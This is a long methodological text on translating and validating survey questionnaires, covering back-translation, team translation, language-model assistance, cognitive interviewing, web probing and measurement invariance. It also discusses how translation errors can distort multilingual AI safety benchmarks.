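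Back-translation also produces an English document that a sponsor or regulator can read and keep on file, and it lets the people who wrote the questionnaire take part. *Linguistic, Content and Face Validity of the Swedish Version* describes the translation of an American quality-of-life questionnaire for people with spina bifida. The Swedish team hired a back-translator with 30 years of experience and sent the issues they found in the back-translation to the questionnaire's developer before interviewing any patients. The developer knew what each question was meant to measure and could use the English text to explain where the Swedish had departed from that meaning.

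A back-translation is less reassuring when nobody knows who produced it. *Who is the back translator* reviewed 105 health sciences studies and found that some reported almost nothing about their back-translators, not even how many there were.

### What the guidelines recommend

Guidelines for cross-national surveys have largely moved away from back-translation. Mohler and colleagues recommend team translation, in which people who know the target language discuss the translation itself. Behr and Hanke call this good practice among survey researchers but note that back-translation remains common in cross-cultural surveys. According to Walde and Völlm, the International Test Commission's guidelines mention back-translation, point out its shortcomings when used alone, and recommend combining several methods.

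Health researchers generally keep back-translation. *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* recommended it in 1993, along with committee review and pretesting. In *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires*, Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues (2017) report a general consensus among the main organisations in the field that reviewing the back-translation is important. They place this review after translation and reconciliation of the drafts, and before a pilot test. *Live well, die well*, the protocol for an international study of dying patients, follows this pattern with two forward translations, two back-translations, approval by the questionnaire's developers and a pilot test in each country. Under the CTAQ checklist, the back-translator also works without seeing the original, and the team discusses every discrepancy.

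Neither field recommends back-translation as the only check, so the two disagree less than it first appears. They disagree about whether it adds enough to the other steps to justify its cost. Coulthard maintains that nobody has shown that it does, and Behr and Hanke describe a general lack of data on how translation methods perform. Where money is short, the survey researchers' position seems stronger to the extent that competent readers of the target language are available, because they can find faults that do not show in an English text.

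### Back-translating AI prompts by machine

The developer of a safety benchmark can use software to translate a thousand prompts into ten languages and back, score how closely each result matches the original, and keep the translations that score above a threshold. This costs little and doesn't require anyone who knows the languages. If it is the only check, the benchmark will have the weaknesses described above, and some may be worse.

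If the same system translates in both directions, it is likely to make the same wrong substitution each way, as Brislin's translators did with *amigo*. Language models are also good at inferring the intended meaning of a garbled sentence, so they may repair a bad translation when translating it back. Using a different system for the back-translation reduces the risk of shared substitutions, but that system may still repair errors.

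Suppose an English prompt requests help selling "snow", meaning cocaine. The software translates this with the ordinary word for snow in a language where nobody uses that word for a drug. The back-translation also contains "snow", so the prompt passes the check. The model being tested gives advice about selling snow, and the developer wrongly records a safe response to a harmful request.

The opposite can happen with harmless prompts that test for over-refusal. Many of these depend on a word with two meanings, as in "How do I kill a process on my computer?" In a language where people only speak of stopping a process, a literal translation of "kill" may sound strange or even violent. Back-translation still produces the original English question. If the model refuses, the developer counts an over-refusal, even though the model may only have reacted to a bad translation.

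If a translator replaces an American law or extremist group with a local one, the back-translation differs from the original prompt and gets a lower score. Automatically filtering out prompts below the threshold would therefore discard some of the best adaptations and keep literal translations, making the benchmark closer to its English source than the version the translators wrote.

Machine back-translation is still worth running as a first pass because it can find prompts that the translation software cut short, left in English or refused to translate. People who know the language then need to read every prompt, including those that passed, alongside the English original and a note on what the prompt is meant to test.

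## Translating in teams

Survey researchers who no longer trust back-translation have several people who know the target language work on the same text. Their usual procedure is TRAPD (Translation, Review, Adjudication, Pretesting and Documentation), which Janet Harkness set out in 2003 for the European Social Survey. Many other surveys have since adopted some form of it. Two translators draft versions separately, meet a reviewer to agree on one text, and pass it to someone with authority to approve it. The team then tests the text on members of the public. It keeps a record throughout the process.

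### The five steps

Translators need more than the source questionnaire before they start. *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr and Zabal, 2020) recommends telling them the aims of the survey and whether an interviewer will read the questions aloud or respondents will read them on a screen. Notes on individual items explain difficult terms and show where the wording needs adapting. At least two translators then work independently, each from the source version. If a country needs Catalan and Spanish versions, for example, the Catalan translator shouldn't work from the finished Spanish one, which may contain new mistakes. The translators write down their doubts as they go, so this step produces at least two drafts with comments.

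Two full drafts cost more than one, so some teams split the questionnaire instead. When a team translated the US National Survey of Family Growth into Spanish, three translators each took a third. Splitting leaves the team with only one draft of each question to discuss. Mohler and colleagues recommend it only for experienced teams, and would like the translators' parts to overlap. Bad briefing can spoil even two full drafts, because both translators could easily make the same wrong guess about the research objective. Metheney and Yehle (2024), in *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*, warn that translators who don't understand the objective often make personal decisions that conflict with it.

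In the review meeting, the translators go through their drafts with a reviewer, who usually knows survey design, and sometimes with subject experts. For each question they can keep one draft, combine the two or write something new. Comparing drafts exposes skipped words and regional expressions, and makes translators less likely to think that only one translation is right. Saying the questions aloud also helps, because people often speak differently from how they write. The Spanish team, whose translators included a Mexican, a Puerto Rican and a Peruvian, spent 21 hours on 503 pages, or about two and a half minutes a page, although many questions needed no discussion because they resembled earlier ones.

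The meeting works less well without the translators, because the reviewer has to guess why they chose a particular word. It can also go wrong if a senior reviewer insists on a favourite phrase and nobody objects.

An adjudicator takes the reviewed text and the team's comments, settles any remaining questions, and decides whether the version is ready for pretesting. Behr and Zabal note that teams with several rounds of review typically use the last round for this approval. This saves time, but if the same people review and adjudicate, no one new checks the text, so a mistake that everyone in the meeting accepted will probably survive.

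The team pretests the approved version with members of the target population by interviewing them about how they understood the questions, running a small trial survey, or both. The Spanish team used interviews to check whether people understood *enfermedades de transmisión sexual* (sexually transmitted diseases) without the older term *enfermedades venéreas*, which has more negative connotations. When asked what the newer term meant, people mentioned AIDS and gonorrhoea, so the questionnaire didn't need the older one. Another project planned nine interviews for each of its Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese versions, then added five to test a second revision of the Vietnamese version. A pretest is of little use if the project leaves no time to revise the translation afterward. The adjudicator must approve the text again after any changes.

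The team documents its work at every step, keeping its drafts and the final version, comments on hard decisions and deliberate adaptations, and details of who did the work. Behr and Zabal advise writing the published record in English or another shared language so that researchers abroad can use it. Poor records may only cause problems years later, when a new team finds an odd translation in a repeated survey and can't tell whether it was a mistake. If the team corrects it, any change in the answers might come from the new wording. Mohler and colleagues report that changed translations in later rounds of the World Values Survey made it impossible to analyse trends in some countries.

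### Who notices which fault

A translation team needs people who know translation, survey methods, the questionnaire's subject and the population that will answer it. A statement from the first round of the European Social Survey shows why the team needs all four kinds of knowledge: "If immigrants commit serious crime they should be made to leave."

Denmark came out as the most tolerant country in the survey, which was surprising given the electoral success of its extreme right. *Cross Cultural Questionnaire Design* (Repke, 2024) attributes this to the translation. People usually associate "serious crime" with murder and rape, but the Danish wording also covered minor offences such as traffic violations. A Dane who wanted to expel murderers but not speeding drivers might therefore disagree with the statement about expulsion and appear tolerant.

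The first fault in the table below is real, and the rest are invented to show what different experts might find in the same statement.

| Expertise | Fault in the target version | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The phrase for "serious crime" includes traffic offences | People disagree because the penalty seems too harsh |
| Survey methods | "Should be made to leave" becomes "should not be allowed to stay" | People who want offenders to stay have to disagree with a negative, and some choose the wrong answer |
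| Subject matter | "Made to leave" becomes a legal term for removing people without a residence permit | People don't consider immigrants who live in the country legally |
| Knowledge of the population | In everyday speech, the word for "immigrants" mostly refers to one religious minority | People give their opinion of that minority |

A good translator might miss the last fault because the dictionary definition of the word is neutral. Someone who regularly talks to the people taking the survey is more likely to know how they use it. But team translation doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice, since the Danish error occurred in the survey for which Harkness developed TRAPD.

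The choice of translator can also affect the results when one person translates alone. Tsai, Lechner and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties*, had 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists translate an English questionnaire into German. Some translated from scratch and others corrected a machine translation. The researchers collected about 250 responses to each of the 32 versions in web surveys. The average answers varied between versions, sometimes substantially, though some of the variation must be due to chance with samples of that size. Among those who translated from scratch, the social scientists were more likely to produce versions with outlying results. This is a reason not to rely on a bilingual researcher alone, as many small projects do.

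### How PISA does it

PISA's versions especially need to be comparable because people use the results to rank countries. For the 2022 test, the OECD had source versions prepared in English and French. Each country was to produce two independent translations from one or both of these, which a third person would then reconcile. The financial literacy test and the operating manuals had source versions only in English.

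A second source language helps translators see what an ambiguous word means. English has one ordinary word for a river, but French distinguishes a *fleuve*, which flows into the sea, from a *rivière*, which flows into another river. A translator whose own language makes a similar distinction can check the French version to find out which is meant, as long as that version is right.

The international consortium that runs PISA also appoints and trains verifiers, who compare each national version with the English or French source, or both. They are native speakers of the language of instruction in the country concerned, and they know about education systems. Unlike someone comparing two English texts, such a verifier could notice that *Sechseck* reveals how many sides a hexagon has.

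Before verification, countries had to get the consortium's approval for any changes to the survey procedures or to the script that test administrators read out. Getting approval first helps because a verifier who knows which changes were approved won't mistake them for errors, as a back-translation reviewer might with the Dutch 150 metres. For the test itself, the OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) have separate sections on adapting the source versions, translating them and verifying the result.

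All this takes a large organisation. The translation firm cApStAn (2026) verified over 24 million words in 52 languages for PISA 2025. For PISA 2029 it expects to support more than 90 translation teams producing over 120 national versions.

Even then, the scores may not be comparable. Analysts could not link Viet Nam's 2022 reading scores firmly to the international scale because 35 of the 87 reading items needed their own statistical parameters there. The OECD published the scores with a note about this. The OECD doesn't attribute the problem to translation, and items can work differently across countries for many other reasons, such as what schools teach.

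### Evidence that teams do better

Survey researchers recommended team translation for years without much experimental evidence. When Behr and Hanke planned an experiment comparing team translation with back-translation, they expected teams to do better on complex questions and on questions that depend on exact wording, such as personality items. They expected no difference when experienced survey translators worked on simple questions.

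Dorothée Behr and Michael Braun later reported a comparison of team translation and simple back-translation, using questions from the International Social Survey Programme about social inequality and the environment. Both methods started from initial English-to-German translations, in which the researchers identified 29 problems, including mistranslations and poor wording. None remained in the team's final version, but 22 remained after back-translation.

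The researchers then tested whether the wording affected people's answers by putting 15 of the items into a web survey in which different groups received different German versions. The data, published in Behr (2022), *Back translation vs. team translation approach*, cover 972 people aged 18 to 65 who answered in November 2020. Answers differed significantly between versions for five of the 15 items, and only one of those differences was clearly due to an error that back-translation had left in.

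The team produced a much better text, but in most cases the improvement didn't measurably change the results. The survey could have missed small effects, since each version would have had fewer than 500 respondents if the groups were equal. The other four differences are harder to interpret. They may have arisen because two acceptable translations of the same question can draw different answers. If so, removing every error would not make the versions equivalent. Behr and Braun still favour the team approach, partly because people who take the trouble to answer a survey deserve clear questions.

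The experiment doesn't show which part of teamwork helped, because the two methods differ in several ways. Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015), whose work Behr and Hanke cite, varied back-translation and expert committee review separately when they adapted the Health Education Impact Questionnaire. They found that the committee added value but back-translation did not. This fits the German result and suggests that the benefit comes from experts discussing the translation itself.

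Neither experiment settles the matter for other languages. English and German are closely related and have plenty of experienced survey translators, whereas a project translating into Chichewa might struggle to assemble such a team. The German experiment also relied on experts to decide what counted as a problem, and their judgement may differ from that of ordinary respondents. Behr works at GESIS, a German research institute that uses TRAPD, and had said before the experiment that TRAPD was ideally the method that should spread. The experiment also compared the team with back-translation in its simplest form. Adding the committee and pretest that health researchers usually include might have removed many of the 22 problems that remained after back-translation.

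Researchers also disagree about the resources team translation requires. Mohler and colleagues argue that it is no more expensive than other approaches, because translators who already know the text make the review more efficient. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, call TRAPD time- and work-intensive, which is one reason they are interested in language models.

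### What language models can take over

Early studies used language models in supporting roles. Metheney and Yehle asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name up to five aspects of an English survey question that would be difficult to translate in general, into Spanish for Spain, or into Mandarin for mainland China. They used 282 questions. They also wrote some deliberately troublesome questions, such as "How many peers do you have at work?", which is difficult because people differ on who counts as a peer. They concluded that the models gave meaningful feedback, including warnings about sensitive topics and concepts that don't exist in the target culture. A researcher could use such warnings to write better notes for translators.

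Haavisto and Welsch (2024), in *Questionnaires for Everyone*, built a tool in which the translation program DeepL drafts a translation and GPT-4 scores it and suggests improvements. Ten people used it to translate a questionnaire into German and 20 into Portuguese. Their translations scored at least about as high as conventional ones, but GPT-4 did the scoring. All seven German translations in the analysis scored 100 out of 100, even though the participants had rated their German at a median of only four out of seven and the whole study took them about nine minutes. These identical scores can't show who translated well. One Portuguese speaker reported that the tool had recommended going back to a wording with a different meaning.

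Sorato and Zavala-Rojas later used GPT-4o mini to translate 26 survey items into German. Experts had chosen the items because they were hard to translate, and two translators and a reviewer had already produced German versions under TRAPD. Five native speakers who knew survey translation chose the better version of each item without knowing which was the machine's. They generally preferred the human versions, but they were unanimous in doing so for only five items, and for five others more of them preferred the machine's version. The judges agreed with one another little more than chance would predict, which makes the machine's quality hard to assess and shows why a team should discuss alternatives rather than rely on one person's taste.

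The model had the most trouble with text specific to surveys or to Germany:

- It gave job titles only in the masculine, where the human version covered both sexes with forms such as *Facharbeiter/in* (skilled worker).
- It translated "junior level non-manual" almost word for word, into something that no German would recognise as a type of job.
- It put the interviewer instruction "Code all mentioned" into English-sounding German.
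- It used *extrem* for "extremely important", although the German word often suggests something radical or excessive.

Examples of earlier survey questions and their translations improved the output more than a list of 477 terms did. An established survey can easily provide such examples, but a new project may have none.

Machine translation quality also depends on the target language. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas describe a 2023 study by Kunst and Bierwiaczonek, who compared Google Translate and GPT-3.5 versions of a personality questionnaire with validated human translations in 33 languages. The machine versions were closest to the human ones in languages from the same family as English. *Can machine translation match human expertise?* tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google Translate on health questionnaires in Arabic, Vietnamese, Italian, Hungarian, Malay and Dutch. All three systems' translation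 scores differed significantly between languages, and GPT-4 did best in most languages.

When translations are scored by their similarity to a human translation, a low score may mean only that the model chose a different acceptable phrase. For example, GPT-4o mini scored poorly for translating "neither agree nor disagree" as *Weder noch* ("neither nor"), although German questionnaires had used that wording before.

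Pretesting can repair some weaknesses in a machine draft. In *Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire*, Sørensen, Gram-Hanssen and colleagues (2025) produced two Danish versions of a questionnaire for hernia patients. Four people made one by forward and back-translation with a committee review. ChatGPT-4 made the other, and a hernia expert helped correct outdated terms and minor grammatical errors. Of 20 patients who compared the versions, 18 preferred the human one. The researchers then interviewed ten patients about each version and revised both. Of the 18 patients who compared the revised versions, nine preferred the human one, two preferred ChatGPT's and seven had no preference.

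The researchers concluded that ChatGPT-4 could replace the human translators if people checked and pretested its work. The preference was no longer statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of equal quality because there were only 18 patients, and the split was still nine to two in favour of the human version. The patients rated how readable and understandable the questions were, but they couldn't judge whether the Danish version measured the same thing as the English.

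A person can also correct the machine's draft before anyone else sees it, which translators call post-editing. In the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, post-edited versions varied less than versions written from scratch and gave results closer to those of the official German translation. But machine errors that the translators didn't correct could bias the results systematically. This is a particular danger for TRAPD, because two translators who edit the same machine draft may both leave the same error in place, and the reviewers then have no alternative wording to alert them to it. Giving one translator the machine draft and having the other start from scratch would keep some of the protection that independent drafts provide.

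PISA plans to try machine translation in all of its languages for 2029. cApStAn will supply the translations as part of the double-translation design and collect data on how useful the national teams find them. Other tools also cover the review step. R-universe's *LLMTranslate* (2026), a software package based on TRAPD, can have OpenAI, Google or Anthropic models translate a questionnaire, translate it back and optionally reconcile the versions. If one model does all of this, though, the drafts may not differ the way two people's would.

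Models can also help prepare a pretest. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) used 20 questions with planted problems and seven ordinary ones from the European Social Survey. The model did best when told to simulate pretest interviews, finding 75% of the planted problems with few false alarms. That could save a team from using real interviews to find obvious faults. A model is less likely to discover what only local people know, as the Malawian team did when girls connected the ordinary word for bathing with menstruation.

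Most of these results come from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Newer models may no longer make the same mistakes with job titles or interviewer instructions, but it is less clear how well they adapt questions to another culture. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a review of language models in survey research, found many studies of translation but few of cross-lingual adaptation, and few that tested models systematically across several languages or populations.

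## Asking people how they understood the question

The Malawian team learned from cognitive interviews what *kusamba* meant to adolescent girls. In a cognitive interview, a participant answers a draft question, then explains what she took it to mean and how she reached her answer. In TRAPD, these interviews are part of pretesting.

### Inside the interview

QRCA Views, a magazine for qualitative researchers, lists four steps in answering a question: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Any of these steps can produce a wrong answer that nobody could detect from the data. Suppose a questionnaire asks "How many times did you see a doctor last year?" One man misunderstands the question and counts his physiotherapist as a doctor. Another forgets a visit in February. A third remembers going roughly once a month and judges that 12 is near enough. A fourth has the right number in mind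 but gives a lower one because he doesn't want to seem sickly.

An interviewer can ask participants to think aloud, saying whatever goes through their minds as they answer. This method suggests few ideas to participants, but some find it unnatural and fall silent. The interviewer can instead ask follow-up questions, called probes. A specific probe asks about one detail ("Which doctors were you thinking of?"), and a category-selection probe asks why the participant chose a particular answer. Interviewers usually prepare their main probes in advance and improvise others when an answer puzzles them.

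A round of interviews traditionally has five to 15 participants, according to Meitinger's doctoral thesis, *Searching for Equivalence* (2016). Ideally the team then revises the questions and tries them on new people. Participants should differ in ways that might affect how they read a question, such as age, schooling and region. For a translated questionnaire, it also makes sense to include people who don't speak the source language, because a bilingual participant may guess the original phrase behind an odd translation.

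Afterwards, analysts label each sign of trouble in the transcripts with its type and the step at which it occurred. This is slow, and transcribing one set of 20 hour-long interviews took 60 hours. Counting problems is of limited use with so few participants, so one person's misreading can justify a change if many others might plausibly read the question the same way. The new wording then needs testing in more interviews, since it may cause a new misunderstanding.

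### An invented example

In an invented example, a survey in a rural district asks, "If you needed money urgently, is there anyone who would lend it to you?" to measure how much support people can count on. Two translators and a reviewer have agreed on the ordinary local verb for lending, and a back-translation matches the English.

The interviewer puts the question to a 58-year-old widow, who immediately answers no. When asked whom she was thinking of, she names the village trader, who doesn't lend to widows. The interviewer then asks how she would pay a sudden hospital bill, and she says her brothers would pay it the same day. She explains that she didn't count them because people don't pay back their brothers, so she doesn't consider it lending.

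Two more participants say much the same. The question therefore gives the lowest score to some of the people with the most support, and the highest to a woman with no family but good credit at the shop. The translators had chosen the right verb, but they live in the capital, where relatives do lend each other money and expect it back, so the sentence didn't seem odd to them. The team changes "lend it to you" to "give or lend it to you" and arranges another round of interviews.

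### Interviewing in another culture

Willis, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *The Use of Cognitive Interviewing to Evaluate Translated Survey Questions* that applying the method across cultures is not simple. One reason is that probing is an odd way to talk. "What does the word 'lend' mean to you?" may sound like a school test to people who have never taken part in a survey, since the interviewer obviously knows the word. They might recite a definition and leave out what they thought of when they answered. Asking them to describe the last time they needed money would probably reveal more.

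Politeness can also hide problems, because a participant who thinks it rude to criticise an educated visitor's work may insist that every question is clear. Interviewers at GESIS begin by encouraging people to point out flaws, but this may also prompt complaints about questions that would have caused no trouble in a real survey.

Interviewers need training in both probing and the language of the interview, and their skill varies between countries. If the Korean interviewers follow up every hesitation and the Spanish ones only read out the script, the Korean version will appear to have more faults. A shared protocol helps, but a strict one limits how far interviewers can pursue unexpected remarks.

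The team then has to work out whether each problem comes from the translation, the source question, or a real difference between life in the two places. Miller, Willis and colleagues (2005), in *Interpreting the Results of Cross-Cultural Cognitive Interviews*, treat this as a task in its own right and take a mixed-method approach to it. A team can correct a translation locally, but a flaw in the source question needs a change in every country. A real cultural difference may call for an adaptation, or it may be what the survey set out to measure.

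Interviewing speakers of the source language with the same probes helps to distinguish these problems. In the invented example, if an American whose parents would simply pay the bill also hesitates over "lend", the English question was flawed from the start. If Americans have no such trouble, the team could interview people in the capital who speak the widow's language. If those people count their brothers, the problem comes from village life and a better verb wouldn't have solved it.

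### Putting the probes in a web survey

In web probing, also called online probing, people answer the follow-up questions by typing into a text box in an online questionnaire. Everyone gets the same questions, so differences between interviewers can't affect the answers, and a researcher can question hundreds of people in several countries within days.

Meitinger and Dorothée Behr compared the two methods in Germany in 2013. Both sets of participants answered ten questions from the International Social Survey Programme about how proud they were of their country's democracy, history, sporting achievements and so on. The researchers split the web survey participants into five groups, so between 105 and 110 people received the probes for each question.

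| | Cognitive interviews | Web probing |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20, from the Mannheim area | 532, from a national online panel |
| Average length of an answer to a probe | 47 words | 12 words |
| Probes without a usable answer | Almost none | 10.5% to 31.4%, depending on the probe |
| Types of problem found | 17 | 12 |
| Cost | €2,140 | €1,999, without programming, analysis or report |

The interviews found more types of problem with far fewer people, partly because participants could interrupt. Remarks made before the interviewer had asked any probe accounted for 22% of the problems found, and improvised probes for another 8%. But only the interviewees had been invited to look for flaws, and some of the flaws they reported may not matter in practice. Complaints that a question was vague made up 12% of the problems in the interviews and 1% of those on the web, where most people seem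 to have made sense of the question anyway.

Web probing was better at showing what Germans in general had in mind. One item asked about pride in the "fair and equal treatment of all groups in society". Of the 20 interviewees, 70% thought of ethnic minorities, compared with 28% of the web participants. In Mannheim, 39% of residents have a migration background, and one interviewee said living there made him think of the city's Bulgarians. Among the web participants, 10% thought of women and 12% of age groups, but no interviewee mentioned either.

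### National pride in five countries

Meitinger then used web probing to compare countries in *Necessary but Insufficient* (2017). The study examined three of the pride items, on democracy, social security and fair treatment. Researchers combine them to measure "constructive patriotism", which is support for one's country that depends on whether it lives up to democratic and humane principles. In May 2014, 2,685 people in Germany, Britain, the United States, Mexico and Spain answered the questions online. About 100 people per country received each probe. Those who received the democracy probe were asked why they had chosen their answer. The other two probes were about which benefits or social groups people had been thinking of.

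Statistical tests on the original survey data, from more than 6,000 people, had already shown that the five countries' average levels of patriotism were not comparable. The tests pointed to social security as the most troublesome item but could not explain why. The answers to the probe could:

| What people had in mind for "social security" | Germany | Britain | United States | Mexico | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
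| Unemployment benefits | 51% | 27% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Health care | 42% | 38% | 21% | 39% | 72% |
| Pensions | 25% | 11% | 68% | 4% | 11% |
| Crime and public safety | 0% | 0% | 0% | 39% | 0% |

The German translation of "social security", *sozialstaatliche Leistungen*, covers any benefit the welfare state provides. In Spain, *seguridad social* is almost the everyday name for the health service. The American question needed no translation, but the agency that pays pensions there is called the Social Security Administration, and most Americans thought of pensions. Germans and Americans were therefore rating different things, and correcting the Spanish translation would not have changed that.

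Many of the Mexicans had understood "social security" as safety from violence. "Crime, drug trafficking, attacks, robberies," one wrote, before calling social security a myth. The Spanish language alone can't explain this, because nobody in Spain mentioned crime. Mexico had recorded 47,515 crime-related deaths between 2006 and 2011, so safety was probably on people's minds. The Mexican participants didn't realize they had misread the question. Only 1.9% of those in the web survey failed to answer it, compared with 6.5% of the Germans, so there was no high rate of non-response, the usual sign of a confusing question. Mexico had the lowest average pride in social security of the five countries, and anyone who saw only the scores would have blamed poor benefits.

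The probes also helped with two oddities that the statistical software had flagged. Mexicans' answers about democracy and social security were more alike than their patriotism could explain, and the probes showed that respondents had thought of crime when answering both questions. For the United States, the software's output suggested that the item on fair treatment partly measured nationalism. Without the probes, a researcher could easily have published the plausible explanation that Americans feel superior to other countries because theirs values equality. Meitinger found nothing in the Americans' answers to support it and left the statistical model as it was.

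An item can still be useful when people in different countries have different things in mind as they answer it. When asked about democracy, 45% of Spaniards and 34% of Mexicans complained about how politicians and other authorities governed, compared with 16% to 18% elsewhere. Meitinger counted this as a real difference in how well the countries were governed. The item would have been flawed if people had reported little pride in their democracy because they preferred authoritarian rule, but nobody gave that reason. The respondents' answers alone couldn't settle whether the item worked, because that also depends on what it was supposed to measure.

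Probing can also check a construct measured by a single question, whereas the statistical tests need several items per construct. Many studies measure national identity with just one question about general national pride. Meitinger found through probing that people's associations with this question also varied between countries, and she advises against relying on it.

### How far to trust the answers

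A small sample can easily miss a common reading of a question. If one person in ten understands a question differently from everyone else, there is a 59% chance that five randomly chosen participants will all miss that reading. With 20 participants, the chance is still 12%. Real samples are rarely random, so the risk may be higher, as the Mannheim interviews suggest.

Participants are also unlikely to be typical. Someone who gives up an hour to discuss questionnaires for 30 euros is probably more comfortable with words than most. Quotas for education help but can't bring in people who dislike being interviewed. Web probing has a similar weakness, because it depends on people who use the internet and are willing to write. Between 8% and 17% of the German web participants refused to answer, depending on the probe, and they may include some who understood the question least.

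Analysts can also disagree about what a transcript shows. Meitinger's coders agreed on 91% to 100% of their decisions, but agreement tends to be high when most answers contain no problem, because two coders who rarely mark a problem will almost always agree. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study by Schaad, Jans and Scott in which three evaluators reviewed ten questions with a checklist. The evaluators largely agreed on whether a question had a problem, but much less on what the problem was. A team that acts on one analyst's reading may therefore fix the wrong thing.

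### Simulated participants

Because interviews are slow, researchers have tried asking language models to play the participants. Timo Lenzner and Patricia Hadler at GESIS gave ChatGPT 4o four tasks based on ten questions that the institute had already tested on people. ESRA's conference programme *Evaluating applications of generative artificial intelligence in questionnaire design, evaluation and testing* (2025) reports their first results. The model's results often overlapped with the experts' when it looked for problems in the questions, suggested probes or coded people's answers. Its predictions of how people would answer the probes matched their actual answers only marginally.

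The model was therefore better at doing the researchers' work than at standing in for the people they study. This may also explain why simulated interviews did well in *LLMs for survey pretesting*, where researchers had planted the kinds of problems that researchers already know about. Checking a 20-item questionnaire took less than an hour and cost a few dollars. The simulated interviews also found different types of problems from those found by a simulated expert review, so a team could run both.

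Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They built 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area, each based on a real person's background and answers to 258 earlier questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 new questions as each resident. The researchers registered its predictions before the real survey began, so the model could not have seen the results. It was fairly good at predicting which questions would get high or low average answers (a rank correlation of 0.71) and very good at predicting which would divide city from county residents (0.88). Such predictions could help a researcher choose between draft questions.

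The individual answers were much less lifelike. The spread of simulated answers differed from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. The model predicted that 85% of residents would say they walked a few times a week, but only 16% did. It also overestimated what people knew, predicting that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, when the true figure was 56%. This is a serious flaw in a pretest, where participants are mainly useful for revealing what people don't know or misunderstand. Bafna and colleagues did not test whether simulations could replace cognitive interviews, and they suggest using the rankings to choose which questions to cover in interviews with real people.

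Simulating answers to translated questionnaires is likely to be harder still. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated respondents, points out that comparability is a problem twice over when a model answers in Lithuanian, because the model learned mainly from English text and is then given the survey in another language. Newer models may imitate people better, but researchers would still have to question real Lithuanians to find out whether the imitation was accurate.

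Another option is to have a chatbot interview real respondents. In *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, Hinck, King and colleagues (2026) tuned one to ask respondents how they had understood a question. It can interview far more people than a human team could. When they applied it to some of the most common survey questions, they found large gaps between what researchers meant and what respondents understood, which experts had not noticed while using those questions.

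### What respondents know and experts don't

A bilingual professional asked to check the Mexican question would probably have approved it, because *seguridad social* is the correct term. She might have remembered that *seguridad* also means safety, but she couldn't have known that 39% of the people who answered the probe would think of crime. She knows the official vocabulary and has usually seen the English version, so she already knows what the question is supposed to mean and can't easily read it as someone who doesn't.

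More experts of the same kind won't necessarily help, since they are likely to share the first expert's education and knowledge of the source text. Expert review is still useful, because an expert can spot a double negative or an overlapping answer scale without interviewing anybody. According to Roberts and colleagues, studies by Maitland and Presser found that both expert reviews and cognitive interviews predicted problems in real surveys better than checklists did.

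Respondents can't do the expert's job. Most of the Mexicans who wrote about crime saw nothing wrong with the question, so asking them whether it was clear would have achieved little. Someone who knew what the question was meant to measure found the mistake by reading what they had been thinking of. The respondents also couldn't have said which new wording would keep the Mexican results comparable with the German ones.

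The developers of a safety benchmark could pretest their translated prompts by showing each one, without the English, to ordinary speakers of the language and asking what the writer wants and whether anyone would put it that way. If a request for help selling "snow", meaning cocaine, had been translated literally, these speakers would think it was about actual snow. A reviewer who could also see the English might well think of cocaine and approve the prompt.

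## Testing statistically whether versions are comparable

Interviews show how a few dozen people understood a question. Once thousands of people have answered it, researchers can also check the answers for problems. To test whether versions are comparable, they examine how the items in an instrument relate to one another, because a fault in one item usually changes how it relates to the others. Comparing national averages won't reveal such faults, because a low average may come from a faulty translation or from a real difference between countries.

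### How one item can shift an average

Most of these tests assume that people's answers follow a simple factor model:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

Suppose an instrument measures trust in other people with four statements, and respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The construct is a respondent's actual level of trust. The loading is the number of points her answer rises when her trust rises by one unit. The intercept is the predicted answer for someone at zero on the trust scale, which researchers often set at one country's average. The error covers anything else that affected a particular answer, such as a misread word.

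Each item has its own intercept and loading, and both may differ between countries. Individual errors cancel out over many people, so a country's average answer to an item is the intercept plus the loading times the country's average on the construct (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023, *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*). A low average answer can therefore come from a low average on the construct or from a low intercept.

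In an invented example, people in two countries trust others equally, and every loading is 1 in both countries. The translator for Country B turned "Most people keep their promises" into "Most people always keep their promises", which is harder to agree with. People there rate the statement 0.8 points lower than equally trusting people in Country A.

| Item | Average in Country A | Average in Country B |
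|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Most people are fair | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Most people are helpful | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Most people keep their promises | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Whole scale | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The scale score is the average of the four items, so the fault lowers it by 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2 points. Country B looks less trusting although its people trust others just as much. A larger sample would only make this false difference look more certain, because the word "always" affects everyone who reads it.

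### Three levels of invariance

Measurement invariance means that the items relate to the construct in the same way in every group. Researchers usually distinguish three levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to the construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct relates to other things, such as age |
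| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The countries' averages on the construct |

The trust scale would fail at the configural level if the item about promises measured trust in one country and religious feeling in the other. It would fail at the metric level if its loadings were 1 in Country A and 0.5 in Country B. Young and old people whose trust differed by one unit would then answer one point apart in Country A but half a point apart in Country B, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that trust differs less by age in Country B.

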